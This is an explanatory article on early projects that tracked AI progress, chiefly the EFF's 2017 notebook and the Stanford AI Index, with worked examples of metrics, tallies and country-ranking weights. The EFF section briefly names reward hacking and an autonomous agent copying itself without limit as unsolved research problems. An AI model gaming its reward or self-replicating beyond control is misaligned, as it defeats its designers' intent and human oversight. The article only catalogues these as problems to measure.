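# Early projects to track and summarise AI progress for non-specialists

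## What the trackers were for and who built them

An AI progress tracker is a project that repeatedly collects and publishes data on how fast artificial intelligence is advancing. Small groups began building trackers in the 2010s, when machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns from examples, started to improve quickly and attract money and press attention. Four became well known. In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American civil-liberties organisation, ran its AI Progress Measurement project, and a group led from Stanford University started the AI Index, a yearly report. Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers with their software and test scores, followed in 2018. In 2021, the researchers who later founded Epoch AI began compiling a database of individual AI models.

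Most of the founders intended their trackers for readers who do not build AI systems, including policymakers, journalists, grantmakers and the general public. The exception was Papers with Code, which mainly served machine learning researchers.

### Claims that outsiders could not check

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its speech-transcription software was as accurate as human transcribers. Researchers at IBM and the crowdsourcing company Appen then showed that people were more accurate than Microsoft had claimed. Microsoft had to cut its error rate by a further 12 per cent before it could repeat the claim in 2017, when it announced that the software missed only one word in twenty on a standard collection of recorded phone calls. WIRED's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?* (2017) uses the episode as an example of how hard it can be to assess even a solid research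 team's results. Marketers of fast food and toothbrushes were also making claims about AI.

Anyone who wanted to check such claims had to look in many places. When the EFF launched its project in June 2017, it complained that there was no "good single place" to find the best results on well-defined machine learning tests. It wanted to know which problems researchers had already solved well, which they were close to solving, and which remained exceptionally hard. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017), the EFF's online notebook of results, merged data from at least eight earlier collections, including one for machine vision, one for speech recognition and one on chess programs kept by the Swedish Computer Chess Association. Where no collection existed, the EFF's staff looked in research papers.

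Yoav Shoham, the emeritus Stanford computer science professor who conceived the AI Index, made a similar complaint in Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*. He said people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI because they lacked the data to evaluate what was going on. Ray Perrault of the nonprofit laboratory SRI International, who helped lead the Index, told WIRED that banks and consulting companies had called him before the first edition came out, hoping for a better idea of what was real.

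The founders wanted the figures for different purposes. The EFF was mainly interested in policy. It wanted to learn which kinds of AI it should start dealing with on legal, political and safety grounds, ideally before any harm occurred. Shoham wanted a shared factual basis for conversation about the field. The founders of Epoch AI, writing in 2022, had a more specific goal. They were extrapolating from data on past trends to try to forecast when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning systems that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did.

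Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that such measurements would help government officials much. He thought they needed a general grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than detailed figures. Peter Eckersley, the EFF's chief computer scientist, argued in the same WIRED article that trackers would become more useful with time. A debate about job losses, for example, could draw on data about how quickly software was improving at certain workers' core tasks. He also said the data had already helped to convince him that the safety and security of AI systems deserved urgent research. This was thin evidence that the trackers were useful, because their use in debates about jobs was still a hope and the only person Eckersley could say they had influenced was himself.

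### The basic terms, using ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. It was the basis of an image recognition contest from 2010 to 2017, and Eckersley and Nasser note that researchers watched the contest closely. Nearly every early attempt to chart AI progress includes ImageNet.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks that people use to score AI systems. In the 2012 ImageNet classification task, for example, a system must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Because every system takes the same test, readers can compare results from different laboratories.

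A *metric* is the rule that turns a system's answers on a benchmark into a number. A common one for ImageNet allows the system five guesses per photograph and counts an error only if all five are wrong:

error rate = photographs with no correct guess among the five ÷ all photographs in the test

A stricter metric would allow a single guess. The same system, giving the same answers, would then usually have a higher error rate, so a score means little to a reader who does not know the metric behind it. (The EFF's notebook uses "metric" more loosely, for a way of measuring progress on a problem, usually with a particular test attached.)

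The *state of the art* is the best result that anyone has reported on a benchmark up to a given date. Martin Thoma, who kept a personal list of such results on his website, listed a five-guess error rate of 3.08 per cent for ImageNet, from 2015, meaning that all five of the best system's guesses were wrong for about 3 photographs in every 100. Charts of AI progress often compare the state of the art with a *human baseline*, the score that people get on the same benchmark. According to the EFF's chart, software had overtaken people on ImageNet by 2016. That result covers only sorting photographs into a fixed list of categories, and does not show how well the software handles other kinds of pictures. Eckersley and Nasser themselves called human performance a "very arbitrary standard", chosen because it was familiar.

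A *parameter* is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, the trained program that does the recognising. Before training, an image model's parameters are typically set at random and its guesses are useless. During training, the computer gives the model a photograph, compares its guess with the correct label and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct label more likely next time. It repeats this with each photograph and may go through the whole collection many times.

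*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that this process takes. Researchers count it in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are additions, multiplications and the like. Suppose that handling one photograph once, including the adjustment of the parameters, takes 3 billion operations, and that the computer goes through a million photographs 100 times. The training compute is then

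3 × 10⁹ operations × 10⁶ photographs × 10² passes = 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

Doubling the number of passes over the training data would double the training compute but leave the number of parameters unchanged, so a tracker that records only a model's size does not show how much computation was used to train it.

### Results, activity and inputs

A tracker can measure results on tests, activity around the field, or inputs to models. For image recognition, results include the falling error rate on ImageNet. Activity includes the number of papers on the subject, investment in start-ups and the number of job openings. Inputs include the photographs, parameters and training compute used for each model.

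Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* separated activity from results, as the "how much" and the "how good" of the field. The distinction matters because the two can change independently. The report, the Index's first edition, found that the number of active AI start-ups in the United States had grown 14-fold since 2000. That growth is good evidence of what founders and investors expected, but not of how well software can recognise images. Equally, a laboratory can set a record on ImageNet in a year when investment falls.

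A rise in training compute shows that developers are using more computation, but models may also improve for other reasons, such as a better training method. Inputs like training compute appeal to forecasters because they allow comparison between models that share no benchmark. For example, the training compute of an image recogniser and a translation program can both be measured in FLOP. By 2022 the founders of Epoch AI had collected training compute figures for more than 100 models from across the history of machine learning.

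The data also come from different sources. Researchers publish test scores because they want credit for them. Figures on hiring and investment often belong to companies, and Perrault conceded in 2017 that some companies might not be willing to release them. The first AI Index used data from suppliers including the publisher Elsevier, the job sites Indeed and Monster, and Crunchbase, a database of companies.

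### Two forerunners

Rodrigo Benenson, a computer vision researcher, built a website of tables titled both "Who is the best at X?" and "Are we there yet?". He writes in *Who is the best at X ?* that he was frustrated by papers that left the best competing methods out of their comparisons, which made a new method look better than it was. Dozens of contributors sent in results, and Benenson checked each entry once. His tables covered only vision. For MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, he listed 50 results, each with its error rate, paper title and place of publication. The entries in his *Classification datasets results* run at least to 2016. The EFF later imported much of his data with a small program and corrected it by hand.

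Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research designed the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) at Stanford. In 2008, as president of the AAAI, the field's main scientific society, he had commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. The panel's questions were too large for a single study, according to AI100, so Horvitz proposed a programme to revisit them over a century. The programme launched in December 2014. A standing committee of experts oversees it and recruits a separate study panel about every five years to write a report.

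*A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (Grosz and Stone, 2018) describes how the first report came about. Barbara Grosz chaired the standing committee and Peter Stone the study panel. They had expected to spend several years preparing, but within months public interest in AI had grown so much that the committee shortened the schedule. A panel of 17 people produced *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* by September 2016. It covered eight areas of life in North American cities, from transport to entertainment, and for each looked back 15 years and forward 15. The panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. It wrote the report at three levels of detail to suit both the public and specialists: a summary, a five-page overview and the full text.

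AI100 is a tracker only in a loose sense, because it repeats expert judgements rather than measurements. Its reports are also five years apart, which is a long interval in this field. Russ Altman, the project's faculty director, said that AI100 needed "a more continuous set of collected metrics" to go with its reviews, and AI100 provided the first funding for the AI Index. The third AI100 report appeared in November 2026. Its panel answered 12 standing questions, compared the answers with those of the 2021 panel, and concluded that few people had predicted five years earlier where AI would be now (Smith, 2026, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*).

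### The main trackers

The table lists AI100, the four trackers already introduced, and the State of AI Report, a yearly survey by the investor Nathan Benaich. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes the survey as a way to help more people understand the research. Each year Benaich also makes predictions and later grades them. A tracker has *lapsed* when nobody updates it any longer, even if the old pages are still available.

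| Tracker | Start | Host | What it counts | Intended reader | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI100 | December 2014 | Stanford University | No regular counts; panels write assessments about every five years | General public, researchers, industry, governments | Active; third report in November 2026 |
| EFF AI Progress Measurement | June 2017 | EFF | Test results, and problems that still lack a test | Journalists, policymakers, technology users, researchers | Lapsed; no updates since 2017, notebook still readable |
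| AI Index | 2017 | AI100 at first, now Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI | Activity and test results, with chapters on policy, education and public opinion among others | Policymakers, researchers, journalists, executives, general public | Active; ninth edition in 2026 |
| Papers with Code | 2018 | Atlas ML, then Facebook AI (now Meta) from December 2019 | Test results, with links to papers and code | Machine learning researchers | Original site closed in July 2025; separate revival since May 2026 |
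| State of AI Report | 2018 | Air Street Press (Nathan Benaich) | Developments in research, industry and politics | General readers, investors, researchers | Active; ninth edition in October 2026 |
| Epoch AI databases | 2021 | Epoch AI | Inputs to models, at first mainly training compute | Grantmakers, policymakers, researchers | Active |

Meta closed the original Papers with Code site, and its address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers, as Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026) records. An engineer at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, has revived the site under a similar name at a new address. In *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026), he wrote that it held about 3,000 results one week after the launch.

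### The steps of running a tracker

A workshop at Stanford in the autumn of 2019 discussed the difficulties of measuring AI. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) summarises more than 40 presentations from it and identifies six general challenges. Running a tracker consists of five steps, which its maintainers have to repeat for as long as it operates, because a table of best results is out of date once somebody publishes a better one.

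1. **Choosing what to count.** Someone has to decide whether ImageNet deserves a place, whether investment belongs beside it, and what to do about abilities for which no benchmark exists.
2. **Gathering the data.** The staff or volunteers copy scores out of papers, ask companies for figures, or estimate numbers that developers have not published.
3. **Keeping the data comparable.** A one-guess error rate cannot share a line on a chart with a five-guess one. Benchmarks also wear out: once the scores are close to the ceiling, the test no longer separates better systems from worse.
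4. **Getting the findings to readers.** A legislator's aide is unlikely to open a file of raw scores, so somebody must turn it into charts, summaries or briefings.
5. **Paying for the work.** This includes the later years, when the launch is over and most of what remains is upkeep.

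## Listing the problems AI has yet to solve: the EFF's notebook

The EFF's tracker was a Jupyter notebook, a kind of web page that combines text, program code, and the tables and charts that the code produces. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser were its main authors. The EFF launched it in June 2017 and kept its files on GitHub, a website where programmers share and edit code, so that outsiders could add to it. In its launch announcement, the EFF said that many AI problems were still so hard that they had no good datasets or benchmarks. It wanted to include those problems too, so the notebook is organised around things that AI might learn to do, with test results where they exist.

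### Problems, metrics and measurements

Eckersley and Nasser (2017), in *AI Progress Measurement (Archived)*, arranged their material in a hierarchy. A *problem* is the ability to learn an important kind of task, such as vision. It may have *subproblems*, which are simpler cases of it or things that a system must be able to do first. Problems and subproblems can have *metrics*, which in the EFF's loose sense are usually tests. Each metric holds *measurements*, which are the scores of particular programs on particular dates. One path through the hierarchy is:

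vision → image classification → ImageNet → 2.25 per cent error in July 2017

Ideally, a metric would specify both what the software has to learn and what data it may learn from. On bAbI, for example, a set of simple reading questions from Facebook, the best listed score was 99.7 per cent of questions correct after training on 10,000 examples of each question type, and 93.6 per cent after training on 1,000 of each. Eckersley and Nasser treated these as two metrics and counted only the 10,000-example version as solved.

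They also gave most problems tags. Some tags name a subject, such as "vision", "language" or "safety". Three others compare the task with human ability:

- "agi" means that most capable humans can do it, so an artificial general intelligence (a system with the general abilities of a person) could do it too.
- "super" means that only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do it.
- "verysuper" means that neither people nor organisations can do it at present.

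In the archived version, 27 problems are tagged "agi", two "super" and none "verysuper", so in practice the catalogue stops at about the level of human experts.

Assigning the tags took judgement, and the authors recorded some of their reasoning in the code. They did not tag the problem of avoiding reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend, as "agi". They wrote that people are only partly resistant to it, and gave addiction as an example. They tagged the detection of security bugs as both "safety" and "unsafe" because they were not sure whether software that is good at finding bugs would make the world safer.

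### Gathering the results

The EFF entered much of the data by hand. For Atari video games, it copied tables from research papers into a file, and a small program turned the text into separate scores. The program that imported Rodrigo Benenson's results skipped more than 30 scores on Pascal VOC, a benchmark for locating objects in pictures, and the archived notebook still lists them as "not yet imported".

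Hand entry also led to small errors. Somebody typed one tag as "languge", and the software counted it as a separate subject. In a copy from about September 2017, Eckersley and Nasser listed the Atari game Pitfall twice under different spellings, but the archived version has it once.

Dates were harder to get right because researchers often post a paper online and revise it later, sometimes with better scores. Suppose a paper appears in January with a score of 70 per cent, and a September revision raises this to 80 per cent. Recording the 80 per cent under the January date would make the field look eight months further ahead than it was. The EFF's rule was to record the first version's score under the first version's date, and to add the revision separately if it was interesting or a record. The EFF admitted that it had not checked this carefully for roughly its first 100 measurements.

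Volunteers could propose corrections and additions. At first they could either install several programs and edit a copy of the notebook on their own computers, or edit a copy on Microsoft's Azure servers, which the authors offered as the simpler option. By about September 2017 the authors had added an edit link beside each table of results, so readers could change an entry in a web browser and submit it for approval. In the project's list of common questions, Eckersley and Nasser explained why some datasets were missing: "There are a tiny number of us and this is a large task!" They hoped the notebook would become a self-sustaining community effort supported by several organisations.

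A few outsiders contributed, and their interests probably affected what the notebook covers. Yann Bayle is among the named contributors, and one of the listed problems is recognising music tracks without singing. The only metric for this task uses a music collection from a 2017 paper by Bayle and colleagues. The best result, 82.5 per cent against a human baseline of 99 per cent, comes from the same group. The notebook puts this narrow task at the top level of its hierarchy, beside vision and translation.

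### One series: ImageNet

The ImageNet table has nine measurements, eight of them from the yearly contest. The score column is labelled only "Error", but the figures are five-guess error rates.

| Date | System | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | NEC UIUC | 28.19% |
| October 2011 | XRCE | 25.77% |
| October 2012 | AlexNet | 16.42% |
| November 2013 | Clarifai | 11.74% |
| August 2014 | VGG | 7.41% |
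| April 2015 | "withdrawn" (from a paper called *Deep Image*) | 4.58% |
| December 2015 | MSRA | 3.57% |
| September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99% |
| July 2017 | SE-ResNet152 / WMW | 2.25% |

The error rate fell by a factor of more than 12 in seven years. The largest yearly improvement in percentage points came in 2012, when AlexNet cut the rate by 9.3 points. Later improvements were smaller in points, with the last only 0.7, but still large as a proportion of the remaining errors. AlexNet removed 36 per cent of the errors that remained in 2011, MSRA removed 52 per cent of those that remained in 2014, and the 2017 winner removed a quarter of what was left.

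The series is easy to check because each row links to the contest results or to a paper. Eckersley and Nasser also kept the withdrawn result in the table and labelled it, so that readers who remembered the claim could see that it had been withdrawn.

### The tally, and the weight of Atari

The archived notebook has 58 problems, 135 metrics and 1,745 measurements. Of the metrics, 66 are marked "solved", 30 are marked "not solved" and 39 have only a question mark. The "solved" labels mostly appear to depend on a target score, often a human baseline. For example, four reading metrics changed from "not solved" to "solved" after somebody added much higher scores. The question marks seem to mean that nobody had set a target.

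On these figures AI had solved 49 per cent of the metrics, which sounds like half of the field. However, 57 of the 135 metrics are games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. Companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI used these games to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward such as the game's score. The notebook counts each game as a metric of its own, and 46 of them as solved. Without the games, the solved share is much lower:

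(66 − 46) ÷ (135 − 57) = 20 ÷ 78 ≈ 26 per cent

The question marks make a difference as well. They count as unsolved in both of these percentages, although nobody had decided whether those metrics were solved. Leaving them out raises both shares:

| Basis | All metrics | Without Atari |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 66 of 135 (49%) | 20 of 78 (26%) |
| Only metrics marked "solved" or "not solved" | 66 of 96 (69%) | 20 of 39 (51%) |

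The same catalogue therefore supports any headline from "a quarter solved" to "more than two-thirds solved". Counting problems instead of metrics gives an even lower figure. Of the 27 problems tagged "agi", 2 (7 per cent) were counted as solved, compared with 61 of their 113 metrics (54 per cent).

The lower figures better reflect the breadth of AI's abilities in 2017. The Atari games are similar to one another, and researchers usually try the same learning method on dozens of them, so 46 solved games are not 46 independent achievements. Atari probably accounts for most of the 1,745 measurements too. The tables for Alien, Amidar and Assault have 20 scores each, and if the other games have about as many, the Atari total is about 1,100.

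Even within one game, the scores are not all comparable. Some researchers started each game with a random number of idle moves, and others started from a position an expert human player had reached. On Alien, one program scored 4,461 points when it started with idle moves and 1,487 when it started from the human positions. Eckersley and Nasser labelled the two conditions but put them in the same table.

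The notebook's tally also breaks the metrics down by tag. The line for real-time games gives the figures 57 and 46, so a careful reader can work out Atari's effect on the total by subtraction. A journalist who took only the total from the page would have missed it.

### Solved on paper

Three of the "solved" labels do not depend on a score at all. Eckersley and Nasser typed them directly into the code.

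Two of these are about fairness. The problem is to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, to correct for a certain kind of bias against particular groups. One metric requires adjusting the program until its false-positive rate is the same for every group, and the other requires equalising the false-negative rate as well. Each entry links to a paper that describes a method, but neither has a test dataset or a measurement.

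A method that meets one standard of fairness can fail another. Suppose that a lender uses a program to assess two groups of 100 applicants. In group A, 50 people would repay a loan, and in group B, 20 would. The program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of those who would repay and wrongly approves 10 per cent of those who would not, in both groups:

- Group A: 45 correct approvals + 5 wrong approvals = 50 loans
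- Group B: 18 correct approvals + 8 wrong approvals = 26 loans

The error rates are equal, so the program passes the notebook's test, yet group A gets almost twice as many loans. The notebook lists several other standards, including equal approval rates. It also confuses some of the names. It uses "demographic parity" for equal error rates, while researchers normally use the term for equal approval rates.

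The labels are defensible only in the sense that researchers had published a way to satisfy one mathematical definition. They do not mean that the systems in use were fair. Eckersley and Nasser wrote in the same part of the notebook that biased decisions were "severe and widespread" in criminal justice, education, insurance and lending. They also listed the broader problem of building systems that can recognise and avoid bias, which has no metric and no "solved" label.

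The third label is for privacy, and the problem is to train a system on private data without transferring sensitive facts into the model. The notebook lists a technique, "Federated Learning", as the metric. Each user's device trains the model on its own data, which stay on the device, and sends back only the changes to the model. Those changes can still carry information about the data, and the finished model may have memorised some of it. To measure this, researchers would have to try to extract private facts from a trained model and count how often they succeed. The notebook marks the metric as solved without such a test, so no later result could have changed the label.

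### Problems that had no test

According to the tally, 34 of the 58 problems had no metric. This overstates the gap somewhat, because the software counted only metrics attached directly to a problem. Ten of the 34 are broad headings, such as "Vision", whose subproblems do have metrics. The other 24, about two in five of all the problems, had no metric at any level. The EFF also noted that tests for some of these might exist but be missing from the notebook.

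These 24 entries are the most unusual part of the catalogue. They include:

- learning an important fact from a single example
- recognising when an answer is uncertain
- learning a new task without forgetting an old one
- explaining a decision in terms that people can understand
- exploring safely when a single mistake would be catastrophic
- preventing an autonomous agent from copying itself without limit.

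A list made only from published benchmarks would have left all of these out, and readers could not have known that anything was missing. The difference is greatest for safety. Eleven problems are tagged "safety", but they have only five metrics between them, all datasets for detecting pedestrians, and the EFF never imported any scores for these. The notebook therefore has 1,745 measurements, including about 20 for each of several Atari games, but none for a problem tagged "safety". The imbalance is partly due to what the EFF had time to enter and partly due to what researchers were measuring in 2017.

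The notebook listed "Writing software from specifications" and "Write computer programs from specifications" as separate problems with separate metrics, although they appear to be the same. It also left out how fast or efficiently systems learned. The authors said they would have liked to include this if somebody had offered to organise the data.

In 2018, Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI* recommended the notebook as the dataset to use for forecasting trends in AI, and Papers with Code later reused its data. By 2018, however, the EFF was adding very little to the notebook.

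### How the updates stopped

Three versions of the notebook show that its growth slowed. In a copy from about July 2017, Eckersley and Nasser had already collected 1,636 measurements, 94 per cent of the final number.

| Version | Problems | Metrics | Marked solved | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About July 2017 | 57 | 129 | 61 | 1,636 |
| About September 2017 | 58 | 134 | 62 | 1,702 |
| Archived version | 58 | 135 | 66 | 1,745 |

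The five metrics that the authors added between July and September all concern school science exams. After that they added hardly any new tests.

The EFF has since added a notice at the top of the page that describes the project as "active during 2017" and not updated since, and warns readers not to treat the data as current. The updates in fact continued a little longer, as the tables contain at least 11 scores from six papers that came out in 2018 or 2019. The last entry for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, comes from one of these, a February 2018 paper on a method called ENAS. The latest scores belong to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019, so somebody was still editing the notebook on or after that day.

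All but one of these 11 late additions concern language, and they left long gaps. On SQuAD, a reading test in which the program finds answers in a passage of text, the best exact-match score in September 2017 was 78.8 per cent. The next entry is from October 2018, when Google's language model BERT reached 87.4 per cent. The chart appears to show a sudden jump of almost nine points, but nobody had entered results from the year in between, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gain came from BERT and how much from earlier, unrecorded systems. BERT and GPT-2 also account for the four extra "solved" labels in the final tally, so it is current to early 2019 for reading but only to 2017 for most other subjects.

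The last commit (a saved change to the files) in the GitHub repository came later still. SourcePulse's *AI-metrics*, a summary of the repository from May 2026, dates it to "5 years ago", or about 2021, and lists no new proposals from volunteers in the 30 days before the summary. A commit can be a software fix or a rewording, so the date does not show that anyone was still adding results in 2021.

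Eckersley left the EFF in 2018. On 10 September the Partnership on AI (2018), a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, announced him as its first director of research. It described measuring progress in AI as part of his "prior work". He stayed connected to the EFF as a fellow, and in October he discussed his measurements on the podcast Rationally Speaking, in the episode *Tough choices on privacy and artificial intelligence* (2018). According to the Internet Hall of Fame, he stayed at the Partnership until 2020 and co-founded the AI Objectives Institute in 2021. He died in September 2022.

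The EFF's notice does not say why the project ended, so the reason can only be inferred. Eckersley's departure is an obvious candidate, since he was one of only two main authors. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the notebook had almost stopped growing a year before he left, and four of the six late papers came out after the Partnership had announced his appointment. Either he or somebody else went on making occasional edits.

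A shortage of people probably mattered more. The authors had said at the start that there were too few of them, and they did not attract enough contributors. The notebook also had to compete with the EFF's other work. Eckersley was central to Let's Encrypt, a service that helps websites encrypt their connections and that had issued 100 million certificates by 2017, according to EFF's *Peter Eckersley*. From 2018, researchers who wanted to publish a new score could use Papers with Code instead, though there is no direct evidence that it drew contributors away from the EFF.

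## Choosing indicators for a yearly report: the Stanford AI Index

The AI Index started with more organisation behind it than the EFF's notebook. Yoav Shoham recruited a steering committee that included Raymond Perrault, Jack Clark of OpenAI and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The committee hired a project manager, Calvin LeGassick. Stanford News (2017) announced the first report on 30 November 2017, five months after the EFF launched its notebook.

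Eckersley and Nasser started with problems that AI had yet to solve and looked for tests of them, while Shoham's team started with data series that somebody was already collecting and brought at least 18 of them together in one report.

### What the first report counted

Most of the series measured activity. In universities, the team tracked enrolment in AI courses and the number of AI papers published each year, which had grown ninefold in about 20 years. In industry, it tracked start-ups, job openings and venture capital investment, which had grown sixfold since 2000. It also followed public interest through web searches and the amount and tone of news coverage. The performance series covered tasks such as image recognition, speech recognition, question answering and theorem proving.

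Some of these series were narrow. The most striking enrolment figure in Stanford News was a 45-fold increase over 30 years in students taking Stanford's introductory machine learning course. This was one course at a Silicon Valley university, and enrolment elsewhere may have grown much less. Shoham acknowledged that the report as a whole was still "very U.S.-centric".

At least some of the performance data came from the EFF, which Stanford News names as a supplier. The EFF presumably contributed test results, since its tracker collected little else. Other suppliers included EuroMatrix, a European project on machine translation, and the computer scientist Geoff Sutcliffe, who kept results on automated theorem proving. When the EFF stopped updating its notebook, the Index team needed other sources. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) thanks Papers with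 Code and individual benchmark researchers for data and advice, but not the EFF.

The first report also contained a composite index, which is a single number computed from several separate measures. Stanford HAI describes this "AI Vibrancy Index" as an exploratory attempt to quantify how lively the field was. The team took three series: AI papers, enrolment in introductory courses at Stanford, and venture capital investment in AI start-ups. It expressed each one relative to its value in 2000 and averaged them. If papers had doubled since 2000, enrolment had tripled and investment had grown sevenfold, the index would be:

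(2 + 3 + 7) ÷ 3 = 4

An average like this depends heavily on whichever series has grown most, and venture capital is volatile. VentureBeat (2017) noted that venture capital investment and the Vibrancy Index itself were the only two measures in the report that had declined slightly. A cautious year for investors can therefore make the field look less active, even if more people are studying AI and writing papers about it.

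### Nine editions

The team has published nine editions, the latest in April 2026.

| Edition | Published | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | November 2017 | At least 18 series, mostly about the United States |
| 2 | December 2018 | More countries; patents, robot software and government initiatives |
| 3 | December 2019 | Three times as many data sets; first tool for comparing countries |
| 4 | March 2021 | Longer chapter on technical performance; chapters on ethics and diversity |
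| 5 | 2022 | More data that the team had collected itself |
| 6 | 2023 | Training costs, environmental impact, AI in schools, public opinion |
| 7 | April 2024 | New version of the country tool in November, with a default ranking |
| 8 | 2025 | Shorter list of indicators for the country tool in November |
| 9 | April 2026 | Separate chapters on science and medicine |

The second edition was largely a response to the American bias of the first. In *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) blamed the bias on a lack of partners abroad. They added figures by country to many of the existing series and found that 83 per cent of 2017 AI papers in Scopus, a large database of academic publications, came from outside the United States. By then the project had moved from AI100 to Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative, which had become an institute, HAI, by the third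 edition.

There is no 2020 edition, but the fourth edition came out only 15 months after the third. The fourth is still labelled the 2020 report in one appendix, which suggests that the team had planned to publish it earlier. According to Stanford HAI's *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the team surveyed more than 140 readers in 2020 and published the summary of its workshop on measurement.

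A report published in spring can cover the whole of the previous year, whereas in December 2019 Perrault and colleagues could report that year's investment in start-ups only up to 4 November.

The chapters have changed too. The 2019 edition had chapters on autonomous systems and public perception, but the 2021 edition had neither among its seven chapters. Public opinion returned in 2023 and had its own chapter in 2026. The record of attitudes to AI is therefore much less regular than the record of papers or investment, which have featured since the beginning.

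The Index's staff changed more often than its steering committee. LeGassick managed the first edition, Zoe Bauer the second and Saurabh Mishra the third. Daniel Zhang edited the fourth, Nestor Maslej was lead author in 2023 and 2024, and Sha Sajadieh led the ninth. Shoham, Perrault, Brynjolfsson and Clark were all still on the committee in 2026. Unlike the EFF's notebook, the Index has continued after several managers left, because a committee and an institute were there to replace them.

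### How the team makes an edition

The Index has three groups of contributors: the steering committee, a small staff, and outside organisations that supply data.

The committee has grown from four founding members to nine in 2018, 11 in 2021 and 18 in 2026. Perrault and Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California now chair it. Members also work on the chapters closest to their subjects. For example, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) credits Brynjolfsson as a contributor to the economy chapter and Russ Altman, a professor of bioengineering, as a contributor to the medicine chapter. Some members work for AI developers such as Anthropic and Google, so they have a stake in what the Index measures.

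In 2026 the AI Index had seven staff and researchers, including one graduate student and one undergraduate, too few to write the report's nine chapters alone. The medicine chapter lists 39 contributors and the research and development chapter lists 33, though both counts include the core staff and the chairs, who appear in every chapter's list. The authors used ChatGPT and Claude to help edit their drafts.

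Companies and research groups supply many of the main data series. For the 2026 edition, LinkedIn and the labour-market firm Lightcast provided data on skills and jobs, Quid on investment, GitHub on open-source software, and the consulting firm McKinsey on companies' use of AI. Epoch AI provided the list of notable models. These partners already collect the figures for their own purposes, so the team can cover far more than seven people could on their own, but it cannot easily change how a partner collects or classifies its data.

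The staff collect some of the missing data themselves. In 2020 they surveyed leading universities and found that the number of undergraduate courses teaching the skills to build or deploy a practical AI model had roughly doubled in four academic years. They have also counted AI laws and searched conference submissions for papers on responsible AI. The team puts its raw data on Google Drive, so readers can redraw a chart or check a claim.

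Stanford HAI has also changed the contents in response to readers, who asked in the 2020 survey for more on technical performance, diversity and ethics, and how countries compare. It expanded the coverage of technical performance with its own analysis and gathered more economic and publication data by country. The team found that the field had no good information on several areas of diversity and ethics.

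### Ranking countries

Perrault and colleagues introduced the Global AI Vibrancy Tool in 2019. It shares a name with the 2017 index but compares countries instead of following the whole field over time. They declined to publish a single ranking because they considered comparisons between countries "notoriously tricky". Readers could instead choose whichever of the 34 indicators they thought mattered.

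In 2021 the team cut the list to 22 indicators and covered 26 countries. In November 2024 it expanded the tool to 42 indicators and 36 countries, and this time it published a ranking, using weights that readers could change. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool groups the indicators into eight "pillars", such as the economy, education and infrastructure, and calculates each country's score in three steps.

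First, they put every indicator on a scale from 0 to 100, because dollars of investment cannot be added to numbers of patents:

normalised value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100

On each indicator, the country with the highest value gets 100 and the country with the lowest gets 0. The AI Index then takes a weighted average of the indicators in each pillar, followed by a weighted average of the pillars. All the weights range from 0 to 10.

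A small example shows how much depends on these choices. Suppose that the tool had only two indicators, each forming its own pillar, and covered three imaginary countries:

| Country | Private investment | Degree programmes | Investment, normalised | Programmes, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 billion | 58 | 100 | 60 |
| B | $30 billion | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| C | $10 billion | 10 | 0 | 0 |

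With equal weights, A scores 80 and B scores 75, so A leads. A user who cares more about education might set the weights at 2 for investment and 8 for programmes. The order then reverses:

- A: (2 × 100 + 8 × 60) ÷ 10 = 68
- B: (2 × 50 + 8 × 100) ÷ 10 = 90

The order can also change while the weights stay equal. Suppose a fourth country, D, joins the comparison with $210 billion of investment and 10 degree programmes. Investment now ranges from $10 billion to $210 billion, so A's $50 billion is worth 20 points instead of 100, and B's $30 billion is worth 10 instead of 50. Their points for degree programmes stay the same. B now scores 55, D 50 and A 40, so A drops from first place to third although the figures for A and B have not changed.

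In the real data, the United States is an outlier much like D. Private investment in AI in 2023 was $67.2 billion in the United States and $7.8 billion in China, which came second. The United States therefore gets 100 points for this indicator, China gets at most 12, and the other 34 countries all score below China. The indicator shows the American lead clearly but does little to separate Britain from France.

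### Where the weights come from

Four senior members of the team each assigned weights separately, and the default weight for each indicator and pillar was the median of their choices. They considered education and responsible AI relatively important, but gave both pillars lower weights because the data covered some countries much better than others. A low weight can therefore mean either that the team thought a subject unimportant or that it distrusted the data, and readers need to know which before they use the sliders to change the weights.

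Missing data also affect the scores. When a country has no figure for an indicator, Fattorini and colleagues give it the median of all the countries for that year. This is easy to explain, but among countries that publish nothing, it favours those that perform badly and penalises those that perform well.

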